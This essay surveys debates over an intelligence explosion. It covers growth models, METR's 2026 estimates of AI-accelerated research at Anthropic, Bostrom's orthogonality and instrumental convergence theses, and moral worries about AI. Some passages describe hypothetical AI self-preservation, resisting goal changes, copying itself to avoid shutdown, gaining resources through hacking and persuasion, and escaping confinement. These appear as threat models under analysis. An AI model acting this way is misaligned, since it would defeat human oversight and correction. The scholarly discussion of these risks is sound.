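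Chalmers has little evidence for the thesis. He points out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems fairly small, but the difference in what they designed is large, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since Turing may have had many contemporaries who were more intelligent but much worse at designing such machines. Thorstad thinks that predicting machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than us is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

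A simple model helps to show what they disagree about. Let I be the capability of AI, and let it grow at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^k

where c sets the overall pace and k determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast. If k is 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and if k is 1.5, about 2.8 times as fast. Starting from I = 1 with c = 0.5 per year, the solutions are (1 + t/4)² for k = 0.5, e^(t/2) for k = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for k = 1.5.

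| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | – |

Only the last column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must stop being true before year four, as the machines run short of chips, energy or something else the equation leaves out. The equation cannot show how capable the machines would be by then.

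After one year the three columns are nearly the same, so it would be hard to tell from progress at that point which one we were in. Even with the slow growth of k = 0.5, capability reaches a hundred times its starting level in year 36, which is still "within decades". Superintelligence could therefore arrive on Chalmers's schedule even if a critic is right that there will be no explosion.

### Whether improvement gets harder

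Thorstad examines a similar model from Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In this model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort put into AI divided by the AI's "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. Then k is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, and 0.5 if recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, which makes k equal to 2. With his numbers, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The dispute about k is therefore largely about whether AI gets harder or easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent.

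Thorstad expects improvements in machine intelligence to get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He thinks machines doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

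This is a good reason to expect each discovery to take more effort than the last, but it does not settle the value of k. Research effort would also grow, since better AI means more and better researchers, and the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity already assume that research becomes less productive over time.

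Thorstad also objects that Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from a misreading of history. Bostrom supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. But the research effort needed to double the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This correction is not enough on its own, because Bostrom's formula concerns the effort per added unit. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, so the effort needed to add each transistor still fell enormously. The objection therefore also depends on Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than the number of transistors.

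He supports that claim with a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

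A straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, so a program whose rating rises steadily has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He says we should use a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence, but intuitions are a poor guide to whether one machine is ten times or a thousand times as intelligent as another.

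### Bottlenecks and limits

A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. Thorstad observes that if nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Improving AI also involves slow steps, such as mining materials and building chip factories.

Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, discusses the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast, while planning experiments and waiting for results take as long as before. A project then takes nine-sixteenths of the time it used to, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding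 would only double the pace.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) replies that an intelligent system would look for ways around an obstacle, as a business does. Yudkowsky also thinks it matters how long each round of improvement takes, and he illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, but a small share of them arrived late, so the reaction doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improved itself by rewriting its software would not have to wait for new chip factories between rounds. It might exhaust those improvements quickly, but Yudkowsky suggests that by then it could be intelligent enough to find faster ways of making hardware.

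Physical limits are a weaker objection to the claim that machines will surpass us. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit but sees little reason to think human brains are close to it.

### Intelligence as one quantity

So far the argument has treated intelligence as a single quantity, but many researchers doubt that it is one. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require this assumption. It requires an ability, G, such that a system with more G can build systems with still more, and increases in G must also lead to increases in some other ability we care about, H. For example, G might be programming and H a particular kind of reasoning.

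This version is harder to dismiss, but its conclusion is less general. People worry about machines that can do science, design weapons or take over the world, and Chalmers admits that these abilities might not grow along with programming. Epoch's results suggest that he was right to be careful, since models that write most of a laboratory's code still have trouble recognising which of their findings matter. Research judgement may eventually catch up, because a machine that is bad at it might help to build one that is good at it, but someone has to show that this happens.

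### Measuring the loop in 2026

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up work on AI, but workers' own impressions are not a reliable guide. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers were 19 per cent slower when they used AI, although they believed it made them faster. METR could not get reliable results from a follow-up, partly because developers were no longer willing to work without AI, as Bowley recounts in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026). In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI had made them three times as fast, at the median, and had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value.

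The most detailed study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on a composite of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively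 attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

If steady progress on these benchmarks corresponds to exponential growth in capability, then for any k above 1 the model predicts that progress speeds up as capability rises. But a single increase in speed could also come from AI giving researchers a one-time boost, with progress then continuing steadily at the new pace. In the model, this is k = 1 with a larger c. A year of data is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

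Forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A simple model published by METR in February 2026 had predicted that AI would not automate 99 per cent of AI research until about 2032.

Thorstad's objections imply that some obstacle will slow the process. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it covers one company and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Thorstad's claim is also about growth over many orders of magnitude, which a doubling of speed barely tests.

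### From superintelligence to danger

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily be good. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could excel at all of these while its only final goal was to make paperclips.

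Chalmers connects this issue to a disagreement between David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could want anything, and Immanuel Kant, who thought it would be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would also be a morality explosion. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain. Bostrom replies that his thesis could be true even if Kant was right, because a machine might plan brilliantly enough to be dangerous while lacking whatever else full rationality requires.

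The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a superintelligence with harmful goals is. Bostrom accepts that designers might build one that values human welfare, but he thinks a simple goal would probably be easier to build in. Chalmers adds that people who create AI through learning cannot specify its values directly. They can reward behaviour they like, but this does not guarantee that the system will have the values they intended.

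Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine with a goal for the future has reasons to stay in existence until then, to prevent people from changing its goals, to become more intelligent and to gather resources. Even a machine with a modest goal might not stop gathering resources once it has achieved it. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips and which, after making them, keeps acquiring resources so that it can check repeatedly that there are 32.

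This would happen only if the machine had no better use for its effort. Bostrom also notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology or strong rivals, and that an agent that needs partners may have reason to make itself trustworthy. A machine with the wrong goal would attack people if it expected to achieve more by destroying them than by cooperating, which depends on how much more powerful it is than everyone else.

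The intelligence explosion matters to the argument mainly because it would create this difference in power. In his book, Bostrom argues that if superintelligence emerged within minutes or months, a single project would probably come to dominate the world. Thorstad replies that a slower rise would give rivals time to catch up and people time to respond. Some philosophers, such as Joseph Carlsmith, now argue for existential risk without assuming an explosion. Thorstad welcomes this but thinks they must then show how machines with less extreme powers, such as skill at hacking or access to weapons, could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He is right that they need a longer argument. But a slow rise would not make either of Bostrom's theses false, and people could still gradually give machines as much power as an explosion would.

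### Occasions to intervene

Some critics accept for the sake of argument that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but argue that people would have many chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this reply. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would depend on them for energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

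Chalmers's argument makes an exception for what he calls defeaters, and a decision not to build such a machine is one of them, so it does not refute the argument. He thought that if an intelligence explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be that people were unwilling to go ahead or actively tried to prevent it. He and Pinker therefore disagree less about what is possible than about how easy it would be to refrain from building the machine.

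Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could do much once a superintelligence existed. It could foresee that they would try to shut it down, and copy itself elsewhere first. It could also get money, weapons or electricity without anyone's permission, by hacking and persuasion. Most of these abilities follow from defining superintelligence as far better than us at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. The argument is less convincing for machines only somewhat better than us, or much better only at certain things. If k is low, such machines might exist for many years, and people could learn from their failures.

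Chalmers considered whether people could study AI in a simulated world before giving it access to ours. Like Vinge, he concluded that they could not confine a superintelligence there for long, because even observing it would let it influence them. He still thought the method was worth using on earlier systems. He also suggested designing the first systems to be strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could examine each generation before allowing the next.

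The better opportunities to intervene come before superintelligence exists, but people can use them only if they recognise that they are close to building something dangerous and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. Developers have been surprised by new abilities in their own AI models, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not prevent the development of such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

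Anthropic's safety policy includes a checkpoint of this kind. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when AI progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the published version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the checkpoint's threshold.

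Recognising a checkpoint is therefore hard even when a company has defined it in advance and let outsiders examine its data. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It also finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish for their knowledge of how far AI research has been automated. A government that wanted to stop these companies in time would have to rely on them for that information.

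## Which moral worries depend on machines surpassing us

Bostrom's theses and Chalmers's argument concern machines far more intelligent than people, but many worries about AI have little to do with them. One way to sort these worries is to suppose that machines never exceed human intelligence overall and ask what remains of each worry.

Even if machines never surpass people overall, meaning at nearly all intellectual work, they could still beat everyone at chess, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and write code faster than any programmer, as they already do. Machines may well surpass people overall, so a worry that fails the test can still be reasonable, though it can be no more certain than the forecast it depends on.

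### Harms that stay the same

Suppose a company trains hiring software on past decisions in which its managers favoured men. The software will probably learn to favour men too. A woman it unfairly rejects has the same complaint whether or not anybody ever builds a superintelligence. If most employers in her trade buy the same product, she may be rejected everywhere, but because of the product's market share rather than its intelligence.

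Worries about surveillance also don't depend on machines surpassing us. The philosopher Vincent Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (revised in early 2026) describes how companies and governments can use face recognition and similar techniques to identify and profile people in real time. A human guard can do this at one door, but software can do it for every camera in a city because it is cheap and can run continuously.

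Müller makes a similar point about false information, which AI can produce more cheaply than employees can and tailor to its readers. He thinks propagandists mainly want to give the impression that any information is as good as any other, which doesn't require brilliant writing.

### Worries that shrink

Extinction is more complicated, because AI could contribute to it in different ways. Swoboda and colleagues separate accidents and misuse from the better-known scenario in which AI systems pursue their own goals against human interests. They note that this scenario usually assumes human-level AI or superintelligence. If machines never surpass us, people have a fair chance of seeing through a hostile machine's plans, so there is much less reason to worry about this scenario.

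AI could still make older dangers worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the example of an arms race between states over AI, which could discourage safety precautions and international cooperation and make war between great powers more likely. Such a war might not kill everyone, but it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons that do. This worry passes the test, though it calls for diplomacy more than for research on machine goals.

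The first superintelligence would also give its owner less power without a fast intelligence explosion, which Bostrom expected to let one project dominate the world. The owner of the best machine would have a valuable product and rivals who were catching up. Companies can still gain considerable power in ordinary ways. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion in the year to April 2021, which would have ranked it 54th among countries by GDP. When Australia proposed that year to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

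People also fear becoming obsolete. If machines never surpass us overall, there will always be something that people do better, so humanity as a whole will not be useless. This is little comfort to a translator who has lost her living to a program, because people usually get their sense of purpose from their own work, not from what humanity can do. Chess players kept playing after computers overtook them, but they play partly for the game's own sake, and few people do their jobs for that reason alone. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman" because she thinks it erases what matters most about being human. If she is right, some of the fear comes from measuring people by their output.

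Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge passed on, concerns how minds of unequal ability should treat each other. If machines never surpass us, nobody has to ask how a superior machine would treat us. People may still have duties to machines, because those duties don't depend on which side is more intelligent. Müller reports that philosophers increasingly think a being must at least be able to feel in order to have moral status. Mice can suffer without being clever, and perhaps a machine could too. Some authors have called for a moratorium on research that might create artificial consciousness.

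### Losing control of a machine that isn't cleverer than us

A machine can only outwit people if it is in some way cleverer than they are. But people can lose control of a machine without being outwitted, as Norbert Wiener explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He adapted the paper from a lecture he had given in December 1959, a year after, at IBM, Good described his intelligence explosion. Wiener doesn't mention an explosion, and he traces the fear of machines taking control back to Butler. He also expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level of thinking "for a long time at least", so his argument already assumes something close to the supposition.

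Wiener's example was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener thought people could probably understand any such machine eventually, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, people might have a working off switch but not know in time that they should use it.

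A machine that we cannot interfere with in time is dangerous if it has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also thought learning machines might one day control nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, since fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that before we start such a machine, we need to know that the goal we gave it is what we really want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

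So the worry about control depends on a machine having a badly chosen purpose and acting faster than people can correct it. The harm depends on what people have connected the machine to. The factory owner loses his business, but the war machine might kill everyone. People could have avoided both dangers by using a slower machine or making the decision themselves. These precautions might not protect them from a superintelligence, which could persuade them to change their minds.

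Wiener thought the danger would grow as machines improved. He compared them to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient, and argued that a slave can't be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

Scientists still worry that people will understand machines too late. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) describes a *Science* editorial in which Eric Horvitz and Robert West warn that people may come to depend on AI they neither understand nor govern well.

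### Weizenbaum on judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had an objection that applies even if the machine works perfectly. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could eventually treat patients.

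This alarmed Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgment. He thought a judge or a therapist needs an understanding of people that comes from living a human life, and that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

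Weizenbaum's objection would apply to a brilliant machine as much as to a stupid one, so it doesn't depend on machines surpassing us. But if a computer judge convicted fewer innocent people than human judges do, refusing to use it would mean sending more innocent people to prison. His case is stronger for therapy, where being understood by another person may be part of the treatment, than for reading X-rays, where patients mostly want the right answer.

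People can also give up their judgment gradually, without anyone deciding they should. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) warns of "autocomplete for life", in which people hand AI more and more of their thinking because each step makes them more productive, until their judgments are no longer their own. In 2026, AI executives argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent machines, but people can lose their judgment in this way with an assistant of ordinary ability.

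### Four hard cases

Whether mass unemployment passes the test depends on how long it lasts. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted that the demand for purely repetitive factory labour would end abruptly and for good, and his prediction didn't depend on superhuman machines. Müller notes that the number of hired farm workers in Britain halved between 1950 and 1970. Workers who lose their jobs this way have usually found other kinds of work eventually. For mass unemployment to be permanent, machines would have to take the new jobs as well, so they would need to be nearly as versatile as people, though not better. The models Epoch AI tested fell short of its standard for staff, but an employer might still prefer work that is 80 per cent as good at 1 per cent of the cost.

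Help with making pathogens is a clearer case, because the machine only has to surpass the person who wants to use it. A chatbot with no more expertise than a competent virologist could still add a great deal to what a murderous amateur can do. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a system specialized in designing medicines that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. It is much less certain that anyone could use such help to kill everybody, as opposed to a great many people, and a pathogen far beyond what experts can design might require a machine that surpasses them at biology.

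Moral worries about autonomous weapons do not depend on machines surpassing us either. The main objections Müller lists are that these weapons support extrajudicial killing, make wars or killings more likely, and take responsibility away from people. None of these objections requires the weapon to be intelligent. Another objection, that such weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, would become weaker if machines improved, and some writers defend the weapons because they might reduce casualties and war crimes. The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop argues in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that Stephen Hawking was right to see an existential danger in the widespread use of autonomous machines but wrong to worry so much about a singularity.

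The last case is a large number of mediocre AI agents. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) treats AI agents as a collective whose members influence one another, whereas most discussions of control imagine one brilliant machine. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 does serious harm. That makes 100 harmful actions a day. Inspectors who check one action in 1,000 would have to check 10,000 a day and would find a harmful one about every ten days. If the agents also copy one another's mistakes, the harm could spread faster than the inspectors can trace it.

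People could still switch all the agents off, unless hospitals, banks and power companies had come to rely on them and would be badly disrupted without them. Butler had this kind of dependence in mind in 1863. It is a real loss of control, and it can happen with machines no cleverer than a clerk, but people can recover from it if they are willing to accept the disruption. A superintelligence with the goal of staying on might prevent them from switching it off.

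### What the expectation adds

Expecting machines to surpass us can change even the worries that don't depend on their doing so, most obviously by increasing the possible harm. A machine with a badly designed purpose can ruin Wiener's bottle manufacturer, and a superintelligence with the same flaw might kill everyone.

A superintelligence could also do irreversible harm. A company that discovers bias in its hiring software can fix the program and compensate the people it rejected. Societies have often regulated technology in a similar way, by passing laws after accidents. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no chance to correct it, they would have to act before anyone was harmed. This is hard to justify to a legislature, and it makes the dispute about forecasts far more important.

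A forecast that machines will surpass us by a certain date also implies a deadline for learning how to give them the right goals. There is no such deadline for fixing biased software, which is already doing harm.

Finally, the expectation moves concern from particular groups to all of humanity. Biased software has identifiable victims, and usually somebody who benefits, so it raises questions of justice. Extinction would harm everybody, which makes preventing it look like a common interest and can draw attention away from who controls the technology in the meantime. Müller suggests that which problems people consider important depends on where they come from. Discrimination is more prominent in some societies, while superintelligence perhaps seems more central to people in rich and peaceful ones. This may explain who worries about extinction, but it doesn't show that their worry is mistaken,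 since extinction would also kill people in poorer societies.

### When delay is the harm

The same expectation can make people hopeful, in which case delay is a moral loss. Bostrom (2003) tried to calculate that loss in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the local group of galaxy clusters contains about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could draw enough energy from each to run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Together, the stars could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling those stars would lose 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second of delay. Even if only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

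Bostrom concludes from this that someone who wants to maximise total happiness should put safety ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, one per cent of that future would be ten million years, so it would be worth delaying for ten million years to reduce the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. Later writers have mostly followed this emphasis on safety. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they often use the phrase for the cost of extinction, whereas Bostrom used it for the cost of delay.

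Bostrom's conclusion changes if morality concerns only people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this "person-affecting" view, nobody loses anything if a possible person never lives. But people alive today might live to see a vastly better future if a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing came soon enough, and some of them die first with every year of delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Counting only who survives to benefit, a year's delay is justified if it reduces the risk of extinction by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point. On the total view, a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough. People who agree about every fact and forecast could therefore disagree about whether to slow down.

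The total view's case for safety doesn't require machines to surpass us, because a future among the stars would be worth protecting even if it took a million years to reach. The person-affecting case for haste depends on something dramatic happening within a lifetime, and a singularity is one of the few things that might be dramatic enough. If machines never surpass us, delay still does harm, such as when patients die before AI helps to find a cure, but this is the ordinary harm of slow medical progress.

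### Floridi's and Müller's objections

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, thinks that expecting machines to surpass us distorts moral thinking. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) compares believers in the singularity to a church with three dogmas: superintelligence is likely or at least possible, it may well dominate humanity, and our generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. He accepts that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He argues that serious worry requires evidence that superintelligence is plausible, not just logically possible, and he saw none. He rated the intelligence of current and foreseeable machines at zero, the same as an abacus, and said that adding zeros together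 still gives zero.

Floridi argues that AI has separated agency, the ability to act successfully, from intelligence, which requires understanding. He expected machines to do more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability, without becoming intelligent. His position is therefore hard to refute by citing AI's later achievements, but it is also less reassuring, because a machine that plans and acts better than people could be just as dangerous if it understood nothing. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, and Wiener's bottle factory example does not require the machine to understand anything.

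Floridi also objects to the singularity on moral grounds, calling it "a rich-world preoccupation" and finding it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios when 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water. The comparison is uncomfortable, but it would also make biased hiring software look trivial. Speculation is a distraction only if it takes attention or money from something better, and whether it does is a question of fact. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for one common version of the charge, that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and add that more investment could support work on both present and future harms.

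Floridi has not softened his position. In an interview published by the Brazilian website Combate Racismo Ambiental, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), he grants that the change AI has brought is surprising but attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. A month earlier he had told the news agency Italpress, in *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026), that the real fears are about who controls what, about data and about the environment. All three pass the test. Interests and greed may motivate some executives, but they cannot explain Good's views, since he had nothing to sell, and a claim can be true even if the people repeating it profit from it.

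Müller, more cautiously, treats superintelligence as one topic among many in the ethics of AI. He objects to discussing the whole field in terms of risk, partly because some of the harms are already happening. He and Michael Cannon have argued that the case for existential risk relies on two different notions of intelligence. In their view, a machine that surpasses people in general intelligence would be able to think about morality, whereas the orthogonality thesis requires a machine that is only good at achieving whatever goal it has. Defenders of the thesis can reply that a machine might understand morality and still not care about it. Müller also reports an argument by Herman Cappelen and his co-authors that people who dismiss the risk of extinction are telling "survival stories" as speculative as the stories of doom.

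Müller concludes that even philosophers who reject the arguments for existential risk should admit that they might be wrong, so the discussion is worth having even if the probability is very low. This justifies some attention but doesn't establish how much. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a good reason to pay for research but not to neglect everything else. If Bostrom's 10³⁸ possible lives count as well, the same tiny chance outweighs every other problem. Philosophers call this reasoning "fanaticism", and Müller notes that they disagree about whether it is acceptable.

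## How press, fiction and a movement spread the idea

Vinge expected the singularity to become a commonplace, and Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to make it one.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil was already known for inventing reading machines for blind people when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005 and *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. His main method is to plot how much computing power a given sum of money buys, extend the curve, and see when it reaches the power of a human brain.

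In 2005 he estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that $1,000 would buy this much computing power by around 2020. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that judges can't tell them from people. He dated the singularity to 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by then, as many as ten billion human brains perform together. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's new machines would perform 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times as many as all those brains.

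In this calculation, 2045 is only the year when the amount of hardware passes a very large round number. The calculation does not include Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected scientists to supply the rest by scanning the brain in ever finer detail, eventually with microscopic robots inside it, and copying how it works. Developers instead built the AI of 2026 by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data. If machines match people by 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the date correctly, even though he was mostly wrong about how it would happen.

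Charles Platt complained that other enthusiasts kept moving their deadlines, but Ray Kurzweil has kept his. In 1999 he gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and in 2024 he repeated both that date and his 2045 date for the singularity.

The books are mostly hopeful. They describe a future with very long lives, minds copied into computers and, finally, a universe full of intelligence. Kurzweil admitted that engineered viruses, self-copying robots and runaway AI could do great harm, and he accepted limited moratoriums on some technologies. But he thought the main protection against dangerous AI was for society to strengthen its liberty and tolerance, because machines living among us would reflect our values. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis will find this protection far too weak.

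### The same forecast, with dread

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. What he read frightened him, and in April 2000 he explained why in a Wired article called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

Joy did not dispute the forecast. He expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every eighteen months. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics because their products, such as an engineered germ or a robot, might copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups could also use these technologies without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment",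 in which people would give up the most dangerous research and let inspectors verify that they had.

Kurzweil and Joy agreed closely about what was coming but reached opposite moral conclusions, so the forecast alone can't explain either one. Only part of Joy's fear depended on machines surpassing humans. He also feared engineered plagues, which a murderer could release without the help of a superintelligence.

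### The Singularitarians

Some readers wanted to help bring the singularity about. Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, whose email list later hosted Vinge's debate with his critics. The word soon came to mean an activist. In 2000 Yudkowsky set out principles for Singularitarians, who were supposed to see the singularity as possible, natural rather than mystical, and good for the world. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we should help make it happen". Kurzweil used the word more loosely, for anyone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life.

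Also in 2000, Yudkowsky cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the arrival of a benevolent superintelligence. Within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of how to make it so. From 2006 to 2012 the institute held a yearly Singularity Summit, where scientists, investors and futurists discussed the idea in public. The institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singularity University, which represented the hopeful side of the movement, opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California to teach future leaders about accelerating technology.

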